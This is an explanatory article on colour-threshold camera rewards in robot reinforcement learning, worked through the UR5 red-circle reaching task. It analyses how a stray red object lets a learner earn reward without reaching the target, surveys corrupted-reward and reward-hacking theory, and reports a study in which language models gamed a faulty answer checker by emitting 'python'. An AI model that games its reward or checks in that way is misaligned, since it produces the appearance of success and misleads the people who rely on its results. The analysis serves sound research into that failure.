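# Rewards computed from colour thresholds on robot camera images, and how background colours break them

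## How a camera image becomes a reward

A colour-threshold reward is a score that a program computes from a camera image by finding the pixels of one chosen colour. Researchers use such scores to train robots that learn by trial and error. If the task is to move an arm to a red target, the program detects red pixels in every image from the robot's camera, and the score rises as the red area grows or moves towards the middle of the picture. The score stands in for the real goal of reaching the target, and it becomes unreliable when something else in view is also red, such as a mug on the table or part of the background.

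### Reinforcement learning

Learning by trial and error from a numerical score goes by the name of reinforcement learning. Time runs in short steps. At each step the robot's control program receives an observation, for example a camera image together with the angles of the joints, and picks an action, for example a speed for each joint. It then receives a number, the reward, and the next observation. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. The policy is the rule that picks the action, nowadays usually a neural network, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting it so that the rewards add up to a large total. That total is the return. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, write it as

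G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards still to come and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. What the designers wanted enters the calculation only through the R's.

Learning proceeds in episodes, each one attempt at the task. Some have a fixed length. Mahmood and colleagues gave their UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, 4 seconds per attempt and a new action every 40 milliseconds, so every episode had 100 actions. Other episodes end as soon as the robot meets the program's test for reaching the goal. Wang (2023), in *Effective Real-time Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Tasks*, used this kind for a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to one of two sheets of green paper on the walls of an arena. The reward was −1 at every step, so the quickest route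 had the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards. Arriving after 40 steps, for example, would give a return of −40, compared with −200 for arriving after 200.

A sparse reward changes only when the program registers the goal as reached. Wang's −1 per step is an extreme case, because even then the number stays the same and the robot just stops losing points. A dense reward varies at every step with how near the robot seems to be to the goal, which gives the learning algorithm useful feedback from the start. With a sparse reward, the robot may try actions for a long time before it first reaches the goal by chance.

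A dense reward can speed up learning without producing the best final policy. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-joint arm 30 times under each of several reward functions. The arm learned fastest with the dense reward, which was based on the distance between fingertip and target. But the policies trained with a sparse reward of −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast when it was large, and about twice as fast when it was small. On two real arms, the advantage was marginal. Vasan and colleagues like the sparse reward because the designer only has to specify how to recognise success, not how the robot should achieve it, though this also makes the reward depend entirely on recognising success correctly.

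### Pixels, colour thresholds and masks

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). Pure red is (255, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255). An image 160 pixels wide and 90 high, a common size in this work, has 14,400 pixels.

A colour threshold is a range of accepted values for each of the three channels. To find red, for example, a programmer might accept 150 to 255 for red, 0 to 80 for green and 0 to 80 for blue. A pixel with the values (200, 40, 50) passes because it lies inside all three ranges. A dull orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 50) fails because its green value is above 80. The program tests every pixel this way and writes a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. The resulting grid, called the mask, has the same height and width as the image and records only where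 the colour is.

Programmers often prefer to set the ranges in HSV (hue, saturation and value) instead of RGB. Hue is the type of colour, such as red or green, arranged around a circle; saturation runs from grey to fully vivid; and value is brightness. García's *Thresholding Operations using inRange* explains that an object's colour is harder to pick out in RGB because it is spread over all three channels. In HSV, the object can be identified mostly by its hue. The scales vary between programs; OpenCV, the widely used image-processing library, runs hue from 0 to 179 and the other two from 0 to 255. OpenCV's tutorial *Changing Colorspaces* gives pure green as (60, 255, 255) and suggests a threshold that accepts hues within 10 of the target, with saturation and value of at least 100.

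Red is harder to specify in HSV because hue is circular and red lies where the scale wraps around to 0. The pixel (200, 40, 50) has a hue of 178. Swapping its green and blue values changes the hue to 2, though few people would notice the difference in colour. A program that detects red in HSV therefore normally needs two hue ranges, one at each end of the scale.

The reinforcement learning library skrl includes an example in which a Franka arm learns to reach a target. With the camera option on, the program converts each frame to HSV, smooths away speckle, and keeps the pixels between (80, 100, 100) and (100, 255, 255), a band of blue-green. A turquoise pixel with RGB components (40, 180, 170) has a hue of 88. Its saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest components divided by the largest, 140/180, which is 198 on the 255 scale. Its value is the largest component, 180. All three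 numbers are within range, so the pixel passes. If the light on the same surface is halved, the pixel becomes (20, 90, 85). Its hue and saturation stay the same, but its value falls to 90, below the lower limit of 100, so the pixel fails.

The skrl program uses these pixels only to locate the target. It takes the centre of the mask, converts it to a position in metres at about 3 millimetres per pixel, and assumes a height of 20 centimetres. The reward is minus the distance between the arm's tip and that position. The episode ends when the distance falls to 7.5 centimetres or the steps run out.

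### From mask to reward

Many visual reaching tasks skip the geometry and score the mask itself. The simplest score is the share of the image that the mask covers. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this share R₀ and pass it through a curve:

R₀ = (number of ones in the mask) / (height × width)

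R_mask = 2 / (1 + e^(−10·R₀)) − 1

The curve makes the reward rise fastest when the mask is small. A mask covering 1% of the image earns about 0.05, one covering 10% earns 0.46, and one covering half the image earns 0.99. A distant target has a tiny mask, so without the curve a step in the right direction would hardly change the reward. Shahriar and colleagues found that training went faster with the curve, though the plain share of the image also works.

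A growing mask indicates that the robot is getting closer to the target only if the camera moves with the robot. A wrist camera is mounted on the moving arm, so the target looks larger in the image as the arm approaches it. With a fixed camera, the target stays about the same size, so the designer has to use the mask another way, for instance by measuring its distance from the gripper in the image.

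The reward can depend on where the object appears in the image as well as on its size. Yuan and Mahmood (2022), in *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, give pixels near the centre of the frame more weight than pixels near the edge. Rewards of this kind are still used, although the mask does not have to come from a colour threshold any more. A real-robot experiment in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) adds three terms at every step: a dense term of up to 0.5 for having the object near a chosen region of the image, a dense term of up to 0.3 for the area of its mask, and a sparse bonus of 10 once the mask overlaps the region sufficiently.

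To give a purely sparse reward or end an episode early, the designer chooses how much of the image the target colour must fill to count as arrival. Wang's wheeled robot counted as having reached the green paper when green filled more than 12% of the image, or 2,304 of 19,200 pixels. Vasan and colleagues later used 20% for the same kind of robot with green sticky notes as the target. For a red blob on a monitor in front of a UR5, they used 1.5%, which is 216 pixels in a 160 by 90 image. These thresholds are judgement calls that depend on the size of the target, the lens, and how close the robot needs to get.

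### Why physical robots get their rewards from pixels

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can compute a distance reward in one line of code, without a camera image. A physical arm can sometimes do without a camera too. In the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, the program drew the UR5's target coordinates at random, and the arm's joint sensors were enough to work out where the fingertip was. But when the target is an object that someone has put on a table, no variable in the program holds its position.

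*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways researchers had obtained rewards: building complete computer vision systems to detect the objects, writing task-specific rules that turn pixels into rewards, and fitting instruments to the environment. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of such instruments, including thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects, and accelerometers for detecting whether a door is open. Each new task requires new equipment, which Singh and colleagues consider a serious bottleneck. Depth cameras can measure a target's position in three dimensions, but according to Shahriar and colleagues, they are less accurate at a distance, on shiny or transparent objects, and in unpredictable lighting.

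Counting coloured pixels takes little setup or computation by comparison. The robot usually has a camera already, because the policy needs one, and nobody has to collect training images or calibrate a motion-capture rig. The program makes one pass over some thousands of pixels, which fits easily into a 40-millisecond step on an ordinary computer. A person can also look at the mask and see at once which pixels the program counted.

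Some people who use this method also criticise it. Wang calls the hand-crafting of dense rewards from images "often tedious and error-prone". *Learning Visual Tracking and Reaching with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes calculating the reward as a significant challenge, even though its target was only a red circle. Singh and colleagues point out that learning directly from images was supposed to remove the need to program a perception system by hand, and that a hand-made reward function brings that need back.

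### One image, two uses

The same camera frame often has two separate uses. It is the observation that the policy turns into an action, and it is also the input to the reward detector, the program that produces the judgement on which the reward is based.

In Yuan and Mahmood's experiment, the policy receives the three latest frames in full colour, the joint angles, the joint velocities and the previous action, but never the mask. The reward detector applies the colour threshold to the camera image and computes the reward. The policy has to learn that the red patch in its input is related to that reward.

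Shahriar and colleagues' program adds the mask to each frame as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, to show the policy where the target is, and computes the reward from the same mask. An error in the mask therefore affects both the policy's input and the reward. In the skrl example, the policy receives 18 numbers instead of an image. Three of them are the target position computed from the colour filter. The reward uses the same position, so an error there also affects both.

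The distinction matters because a distractor (anything in view that is irrelevant to the task) causes different problems on the two paths. If it causes errors only in the policy, the robot acts badly and receives a low reward, so the learning algorithm still has a correct signal from which to improve. If it causes errors in the reward detector, the signal itself is wrong, and more effective learning makes the problem worse. The reward detector can also be switched off after training, while the policy still needs its images, so behaviour learned from a mistaken reward can persist long after the detector is gone. When researchers measure progress by the return, as they commonly do, they are using the faulty detector's own rewards to evaluate what the robot learned from them.

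A colour threshold tests whether a pixel's three colour values fall within set ranges, but the robot's task is to reach a particular object. The test matches the task as long as the target is the only object of its colour in view and keeps that colour under the light in the room. A distractor of the same colour produces false positives, which are pixels wrongly counted as target, and a shadow can produce false negatives, which are target pixels that the program misses. In most uses of computer vision, such errors more or less average out. They are more serious for a learning robot because its algorithm favours whatever behaviour raises the reward, and with a wrist camera the robot's own movements determine what is in the picture. If pointing the camera at a red chair scores higher than reaching the red target, the algorithm favours pointing at the chair. Behaviour that earns reward through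 such a flaw without achieving the goal is called reward exploitation.

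## The red circle on a white screen: the UR5 reaching task

In Yuan and Mahmood's experiment, a computer monitor shows a red circle on a white background. A UR5 arm with a colour camera on its wrist stands in front of the monitor and has to bring the camera as close to the circle as it can. Other researchers, most of them connected with the University of Alberta, reused the task on the same arm or a different one and changed the reward function. Their papers give nearly all the numbers, so a reader can calculate by hand how much reward a single red pixel adds.

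### The set-up

Yuan and Mahmood built the task to study timing rather than rewards. Most reinforcement learning programs pick an action, update the neural networks, then pick the next action. A simulator pauses during the update, but a real arm keeps moving. Asynchronous learning chooses actions and updates the networks in parallel. To compare the two methods, Yuan and Mahmood needed a task that a robot could learn in an afternoon.

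At the start of each 4-second episode, the monitor shows the circle at a random position. In Reaching, the circle stays there, and in Tracking, it drifts across the screen and bounces off the edges. The policy sets the speeds of five of the six joints, up to 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) per second in either direction. Safety limits keep the tip of the arm inside a box of 0.8 by 0.7 by 0.7 metres, according to Yuan's 2021 thesis on the same experiments. After each episode, the arm takes about 3 seconds to return to its starting posture.

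Each run lasted two hours and began with an untrained policy. With small images and small updates, the sequential and asynchronous programs did about equally well. When each update used 512 stored samples instead of 128, the sequential program could act only every 200 milliseconds, and its returns fell, more in Tracking than in Reaching. The asynchronous program still acted every 40 milliseconds and learned both tasks. The whole study took 80 runs and nearly 200 hours on the robot.

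### The reward, term by term

At every step the program computes

R = 800 · (1 / hw) · Σ MᵢⱼWᵢⱼ − (|π − (ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃)| + |ω₄ + ω₅|)

where the image is h pixels high and w pixels wide, M is the mask, W is a grid of weights with the same shape, and ω₁ to ω₅ are the angles of the five moving joints in radians. The sum runs over all pixels. The first part of the formula is therefore 800 times the average, over the whole image, of mask times weight. The second part is a penalty.

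Moving the camera closer to the circle increases the reward because the mask then contains more red pixels. Halving the camera's distance to the flat circle roughly quadruples the number of red pixels, for example from 9 to 36. The reward therefore rises slowly while the arm is far from the screen and steeply when it is near.

The weights reward the arm for centring the circle in the image. They are 1 in the middle and fall to 0 at the edges, quadratically according to Yuan's thesis. A red circle near the border gives little reward even if it is large, and the arm can raise its reward by turning the camera towards the circle without getting any closer. With a wrist camera, centring the circle also helps the arm keep it in view as it approaches.

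Dividing by hw makes the reward independent of resolution. Yuan and Mahmood also ran the task with images of 320 by 180 pixels, in which the same circle covers four times as many pixels and each pixel counts for a quarter as much.

The penalty is meant to stop the arm from twisting its joints too much. It is zero when the first three angles add up to π (180 degrees) and the other two add up to 0, and it grows by 1 for every radian that either sum is off. Because the formula uses sums, two joints in the same group can turn by equal amounts in opposite directions without changing the penalty, so it discourages only some contorted postures. Separate limits on the joint angles prevent the arm from colliding with itself.

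The factor of 800 scales the first part of the reward relative to the penalty. Suppose the mask contains 40 red pixels with an average weight of 0.9, and the two joint sums are off by 0.3 and 0.2 radians. The first part is 800 × 36 / 14,400 = 2.0, the penalty is 0.5, and the reward is 1.5. Without the factor, the first part would be 0.0025, and the arm would learn little except to hold a posture that keeps the penalty low.

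### What one red pixel is worth

Two later studies, *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) and a subsequent one by Vasan and colleagues, simplified the reward by dropping the joint penalty but kept the factor of 800 and the centre weights. They lengthened the episode to 6 seconds, or 150 steps, and clipped the reward to between 0 and 4. The upper limit matters a great deal, but the lower limit has no effect because a sum of red pixels cannot be negative.

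With 14,400 pixels in the image, a red pixel with a weight of 1 adds 800 / 14,400, or about 0.056, to the reward, so 72 such pixels bring it to its maximum of 4. They cover 0.5% of the image, the area of a circle less than 10 pixels across. The arm earns the largest possible return for an episode, 150 × 4 = 600, if 72 fully weighted red pixels are in view at every step.

The figure of 72 assumes that every red pixel has a weight of 1, which is strictly true only at the centre. The number of extra pixels needed to reach the cap depends on how the weights fall off, and "quadratically from 1 to 0" fits more than one curve. If d is the distance from the centre as a fraction of the distance to the edge, the weight could be 1 − d² or (1 − d)². Halfway out, the first gives 0.75 and the second 0.25, so reaching the cap there would take 96 red pixels with the first curve and 288 with the second. The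 difference is slight for a small circle in the middle of the image. If the weights reach zero 45 pixels from the centre, the distance to the top edge, such a circle needs about 73 pixels with the first curve and about 85 with the second.

Grooten and colleagues report the average reward per step in the last tenth of an episode, when the arm should have reached the target. With the plain white background, it ranged from 1.18 to 1.95 across four learning algorithms, equivalent to 21 to 35 fully weighted pixels. Even the best of the four can have earned the capped reward on at most about half of those steps.

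### A bean bag instead of a screen

Wang, Vasan and Mahmood (2022), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotics Utilizing Local and Remote Computers*, reused Yuan and Mahmood's task and reward unchanged. Their system, ReLoD, splits learning between a small computer attached to the robot and a powerful one elsewhere. Wang's thesis reports that returns were about 28% lower on average on a laptop alone than on a workstation. Choosing actions on the laptop and updating the networks on the workstation recovered most of the loss, and the best average return was more than 90% of the workstation's.

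Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues (2025), in *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot*, used ReLoD to repeat the timing comparison on a Franka arm, which has seven joints. The target was now a small red bean bag on a table. A thread tied the bag to the arm, which helped to put it in a new random position for each episode. The reward is

R = 0.25 · δt · (number of ones in the mask) / (h · w)

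where δt is the length of a step in milliseconds. With 40-millisecond steps, the reward is 10 times the share of the image that the mask covers. Multiplying by δt keeps the totals comparable when one program acts more often than another. If the bag filled the whole image for all 6 seconds, the return would be 1,500 with 150 steps of 40 milliseconds and also with 75 steps of 80 milliseconds.

This version has no centre weights, so a red pixel in the corner counts as much as one in the middle. Aiming still helps somewhat, because if the arm moves in on a bag near the border, part of the bag leaves the frame. The reward also has no cap, so it keeps rising until red fills the frame.

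Parsaee and colleagues carried out 100 runs of about two hours each, 25 for each of four settings. The asynchronous programs achieved clearly higher returns, and the one with high-resolution images beat both synchronous programs despite making fewer updates. Experiments on physical robots more typically use five runs per setting, and the 25 here make the comparison of the learning programs convincing. The runs are weaker evidence about the reward, because the researchers measured performance by the return and not by the distance between the camera and the bag.

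### Rewards for arriving

The same camera and mask can also give a sparse reward. In one experiment by Grooten and colleagues, the UR5 receives +1 on each step when its camera is close enough to the red target, according to a preset threshold, and 0 otherwise. The episode continues after the arm arrives, so the arm collects the most reward by reaching the target early and staying there.

Vasan and colleagues gave a reward of −1 per step and ended the episode when the arm reached the target, so staying there earned nothing.

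The test for arrival uses the target's share of the image, without centre weights. The threshold is 1.5% for the circle on the monitor and 12%, or 1,728 pixels, for the bean bag in front of the Franka. A fourth robot, a 10-centimetre home robot called Vector, had to find its charger, and the symbol on the charger had to fill roughly a quarter of the image and also be centred. These tests use the target's size in the image, rather than a measured distance, to determine whether the robot is near it.

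The table shows the reward each version gives for the same image, which has a red target in the middle, with all weights set to 1 and no joint penalty.

| Share of image that is red | Yuan and Mahmood | Capped version (Grooten and colleagues) | Parsaee and colleagues, 40 ms steps | Vasan and colleagues, UR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 14 pixels) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.5% (72 pixels) | 4 | 4 | 0.05 | −1 |
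| 1% (144 pixels) | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 2% (288 pixels) | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | episode ends |

If the UR5 in the −1 version has not reached the circle after 6 seconds, the program moves the arm back to a set posture, leaves the circle where it is and continues the same episode. The time spent on the reset also lowers the return. Vasan and colleagues give the example of a task with a limit of 100 steps and a reset that takes 20 steps. A robot that times out three times and then reaches the target after 25 more steps has a return of −385.

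Vasan and colleagues concluded from simulations that learning works if random movements reach the goal at least about 10 times in 20,000 steps. The UR5 averaged 14.4 such hits. The Franka averaged 13.0 with a 6-second limit but only 7.8 with a 30-second limit, because a long limit leaves the arm stuck for longer in places from which it rarely finds the target. A lower arrival threshold gives more hits by chance, but it also accepts an arm that is further from the target. In a single demonstration on each arm, they started with an easy test for arrival and made it stricter during training.

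All four robots learned their tasks within a few hours using a constant reward, which weakens the case for dense rewards in simple reaching tasks.

In simulation, where the direct comparison with dense rewards is clearest, policies trained with −1 per step reached the target sooner than dense-reward policies. When scored by the dense reward, they also did about as well as those policies if the target was large, and better if it was small. Policies trained with a dense reward, or with +1 for contact, had trouble stopping on the target, which the −1 version required.

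On the real arms, Vasan and colleagues tested the trained policies in 2,500 episodes on the UR5 and 1,000 on the Franka. The −1 policies reached the target marginally faster and stayed on it for longer. But the dense reward in this test was the capped one, which stops rising once the weighted red area reaches 0.5% of the image. Arrival requires more than 1.5% on the UR5 and more than 12% on the Franka. If the researchers used those thresholds to count the steps to the goal, they judged the dense-reward policies on a degree of closeness they had not been rewarded for. The result is stronger evidence against this dense reward than against dense rewards in general.

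### Why the white screen keeps the colour rule accurate

The published descriptions of the task don't give the numerical colour limits. Yuan's thesis mentions a colour threshold, Wang's thesis mentions a target colour, and Grooten and colleagues add only that the thresholds apply to RGB values. Readers have to look in the published code for the exact limits.

Almost any sensible colour limits can separate a red circle from a white screen. The example limits in the previous section accept red values from 150 to 255 and green and blue values from 0 to 80. A pure red circle falls within all three ranges. White falls within the red range, but its green and blue values of 255 are far too high. A darker exposure turns the white to grey, but grey has equal red, green and blue values, so it cannot have a red value of at least 150 and a green value of at most 80. Changes in brightness therefore cannot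 make the background pass as red. Only strongly coloured light could do that, by raising the red value of the white areas to almost twice the green value.

The monitor also produces its own light, so the circle's colour depends less on the room's lamps than a painted object's would. The screen has no folds or shaded sides, unlike a bean bag, which can have dark patches that fall below the lower limit for red. It can also show the circle in a new place for every episode without anyone touching the equipment.

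The exact limits matter at the edge of the circle, where a camera pixel covers some red and some white and comes out pink. If the camera averages the two colours, a green limit of 80 accepts pixels that are up to 31% white, and a limit of 160 accepts up to 63%. A circle of 72 pixels has an edge about 30 pixels long, so raising the limit from 80 to 160 would add roughly 9 pixels to the mask and 0.5 to the reward. Two laboratories with slightly different limits would therefore get different returns from identical movements. Within one laboratory the error hardly matters, because it always has the same sign and the reward still rises as the camera approaches.

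All of this applies only to what is on the screen. The safety box limits where the tip of the arm can go, but the camera can still turn and capture the room beyond the monitor. The same colour rule applies there, so any red object in view would count towards the reward.

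## What a second red object does to the reward

Suppose someone leaves a red mug on the table beside the monitor. How much it harms the UR5's training depends more on whether the arm's movements can change the number of red pixels the mug adds than on the number itself. The analysis below is derived from the published reward formulas, not from robot experiments, and the mug and other stray red objects are hypothetical.

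### True, false and missed pixels

Let T be the total weight of the target pixels in an image, F the total weight of the false positives, and M the total weight of the target pixels that the colour threshold misses. Before any cap or joint penalty, the measured reward is

R = (T + F − M) / 18

because 800 / 14,400 is 1/18. A detector without errors would give T / 18.

A learning algorithm uses the reward to compare one behaviour with another. Take two policies, A and B, and add up T, F and M for each over a whole episode. Then

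measured lead of B over A = true lead of B over A + [(F_B − F_A) − (M_B − M_A)] / 18

When two policies are compared, errors that are equally large under both cancel out, but unequal errors can reverse their ranking. If policy A keeps 35 target pixels in view at every step, while policy B keeps 10 target pixels and 30 false ones, B scores as if it had 40 target pixels and ranks above A.

Missed pixels follow the same rule. If dim light hides a fifth of the target at every distance, the target's contribution to the reward shrinks by a fifth everywhere, and the arm's positions keep the same ranking. But if the arm casts a shadow on a bean bag as it approaches, the threshold misses more pixels the closer the arm gets, and the arm may earn the most reward by staying farther away.

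### Red that is always in view

A strip of red tape on the gripper would appear in the same place in every image from a wrist camera. If it covers 18 pixels of full weight, it adds 1 to the reward at every step. Over a 150-step episode, this adds 150 to the return of every policy, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

The constant can still affect how fast the arm learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) confirms that adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but links a positive constant to more conservative behaviour during learning. If the program initially values every action at about zero, a positive constant makes the actions it has tried look better than those it hasn't, so it explores less.

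Because the reward is capped at 4 per step, a constant number of false pixels leaves less room for target pixels to raise it. Suppose policy A keeps 30 target pixels in view at every step, while policy B has 72 in view half the time and none otherwise. Without false pixels, A averages 1.67 per step and B averages 2. With 36 false pixels always in view, A averages 3.67. B still gets 4 when the target is in view and 2 otherwise, averaging 3, so A now scores higher.

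When episodes end on arrival, a constant error can also make staying away score higher than arriving. Suppose the reward is −1 per step and the error adds 1.5, making it +0.5. Arriving after 40 steps then returns 20, while staying away for 150 steps returns 75. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. It should keep alternating if every step gives +1 and end the episode at once if every step gives −1. Rewards inferred from human preferences have the same problem, because the preferences don't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that this may partly explain why researchers often give all episodes the same length.

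### Red that comes and goes on its own

Some false pixels vary independently of the robot's actions, such as those from sensor noise or from a person in a red jacket walking past a fixed camera. On average they add the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy remains the best, but the variation makes it harder to tell from each episode which policy that is.

Without the cap, 72 false pixels on a random tenth of the steps would raise the average return by 60 and give it a standard deviation of about 15. An experimenter would then need about 8 episodes of each policy to separate two policies whose true returns differ by 15, if the standard is a gap of two standard errors. If the person in red instead stands in view for the whole of one episode in ten, the average error is still 60. But because each error lasts a whole episode, the standard deviation rises to 180, and the same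 comparison takes about 1,150 episodes of each policy.

The mathematics is simplest for a detector that reports only arrival or no arrival. Let r be 1 if the robot has really arrived and 0 otherwise, p the false positive rate, and m the false negative rate. If the errors depend on nothing but r,

average measured reward = p + (1 − p − m) · r

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language models trained with automatic checkers, gives this formula. With p = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the average reward is 0.1 away from the target and 0.8 at the target. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but the reward is still higher at the target. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, under one common method of training language models, learning advances if 1 − p − m is positive, stalls if it is zero and reverses if it is negative.

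If the error rates are known, a program can remove the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each measured reward with a surrogate that has the correct average. In the example, a reported arrival would count as 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a reported non-arrival as −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. These rewards average 1 at the target, where 80% of reports are arrivals, and 0 away from it, where 10% are. The correction makes the rewards more variable. The upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p − m)², where p and m are the error rates. This factor is about 2 here but would be 25 if both error rates were 40%.

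Wang and colleagues proved that a standard learning algorithm still finds the best policy with the surrogate. They also tested the surrogate on simulated control tasks and Atari games with artificial errors. The proof covers finite problems in which the errors can be inverted, which in the two-outcome case means that 1 − p − m is not zero. Their main analysis also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward. The later *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the same assumption.

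Sensor noise may come close to satisfying this assumption, but a mug doesn't. With the circle out of view, the true reward is 0 whether the camera faces a white wall or the mug, yet the error rate is 0% for the wall and 100% for the mug. If the mug appears in 1% of the views used to estimate p, the corrected reward for looking at it is still 1. Repeated measurement doesn't help either. When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by treating the most common reward in a given situation as the true one. The mug gives the same wrong reward every time, so this method would treat that reward as true.

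### Red that the robot can find

With a wrist camera, the arm's actions determine whether the mug is in view and how large it looks. F rises as the camera approaches the mug, just as T rises near the circle, and turning towards the mug raises the weights of its pixels. The dense reward therefore guides the arm to the mug through the same small improvements that were meant to guide it to the circle. The robot can't aim a fixed camera, but its arm can still cover or uncover coloured pixels, as an arm did in the coloured-block experiment described later.

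Under the capped reward that Vasan and colleagues use for the UR5, a red mug that fills 72 weighted pixels gives the robot the maximum reward of 4 per step, or 600 over an episode. This is the same total as for perfect reaching, even if the target circle is never in view.

Even a much smaller mug would yield about as much reward as the policies that real arms learn. Near the end of an episode, the best algorithm in the plain-background test by Grooten and colleagues averaged 1.95 per step. A mug filling 36 weighted pixels gives 2. Finding the mug may also be easier to learn than finding the circle, because only the circle moves between episodes. The arm starts each episode in the same posture, so one fixed movement could find the mug every time without using the camera image.

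The cap at least limits how much reward the mug can add. In Yuan and Mahmood's original formula, a mug covering 5% of the image with an average weight of 0.8 would add 32 per step. Their joint penalty subtracts only 1 per radian, so it would do little to stop an arm from turning towards the mug.

The mug can distort the task even when the circle is in view. If the mug and the circle each contribute 36 weighted pixels, the total reaches the 72 needed for the maximum reward. The arm can then stop about 1.4 times as far from the circle as it could if the circle had to supply all 72.

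If the mug never appears in the camera image while the arm explores, the arm gets no reward from it. If random movements bring the arm close enough to the mug about 10 times in 20,000 steps, which Vasan and colleagues found sufficient with a sparse reward, it can presumably learn to go there just as well.

The clearest controlled evidence comes from language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do sums with decimals and introduced errors into the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy collapsed, ending at 0.6% compared with 85.6% for a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. The error rate at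 the start didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it depends on how often the untrained model produces the trigger and how much higher those outputs score than the rest. For the mug, the corresponding quantities are how often it comes into view as the arm explores and how much reward it gives.

### Corrupted rewards and reward hacking

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) allows the error to depend on the state, which for the arm means its posture and surroundings. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. A state with the mug in view has a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 4, so this model fits the case, unlike the perturbed-reward model.

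Their first theorem measures failure by regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with one that knew the facts from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest regret any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good and bad states are swapped and the corruption is changed so that the observed rewards are identical. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it must do poorly in at least one of them. For the UR5, the target could be the circle in one world and the mug in the other. The theorem's premise is too pessimistic for the person who designed the task, who knows which object matters, but a standard learning algorithm receives only the reward values.

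False rewards can do serious harm even when they are rare. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which at most two states have false rewards, the learner can stay in any state it likes, and true reward is plentiful. A learner that maximises observed reward can still miss nearly all of that true reward. With 100 states at risk, its average regret is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, not a prediction for a particular table.

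"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" traces the difficulty to the learner observing a state's reward only while in that state, so no observation from elsewhere contradicts the high reward at the mug. If the learner can also get information about a state from other states, it can recover the true reward when at least one of those sources is known to be safe, or when more than 2q of them provide information about the state, where q is the largest number that can be wrong. If one source may be wrong, three are enough for a majority vote. Three cameras with the same colour threshold wouldn't qualify, because the mug could trigger a false reward in all of them at once.

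Everitt and colleagues also consider choosing at random among states with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. Their bound on average regret is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are. The bound doesn't carry over to this task because it requires many states with high true reward, and most of the arm's postures show no red at all.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation. Two reward functions are hackable with respect to a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. The mug creates such a pair, because a policy that keeps 72 mug pixels in view has a higher measured return but a lower true return than one that keeps 35 circle pixels in view.

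Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one ranks all policies equally. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, while the UR5 has continuous joint speeds. The definition of hackability still applies to the arm, because it requires only one pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. A trivial reversal caused by a few pink edge pixels counts the same as one in which a mug replaces the intended target. Skalse and colleagues also stress that training won't necessarily exploit a hackable reward.

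For any finite set of policies, some reward functions differ without being hackable. Whether the reward can be hacked therefore depends on the set of policies as well as the detector. If joint limits keep the camera from ever pointing at the mug, no available policy can earn reward from it, even though the colour threshold is just as faulty.

### A false arrival

Under the sparse reward, the UR5 receives −1 per step until red covers more than 1.5% of the image, which ends the episode. If the arm can move to where the red mug covers that much of the image by step 5, the return is −5, compared with −40 for reaching the real circle at step 40. Stopping at the mug therefore earns a return 35 higher and ends the episode before the arm can reach the circle.

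Looking at the mug first can raise the arm's average return even if the detector usually rejects the mug. Suppose the detector accepts the mug at step 5 with probability s, and otherwise the arm continues to the circle and arrives at step 45. The average return is then −45 + 40s, which is higher than the −40 from going straight to the circle when s is greater than 1/8.

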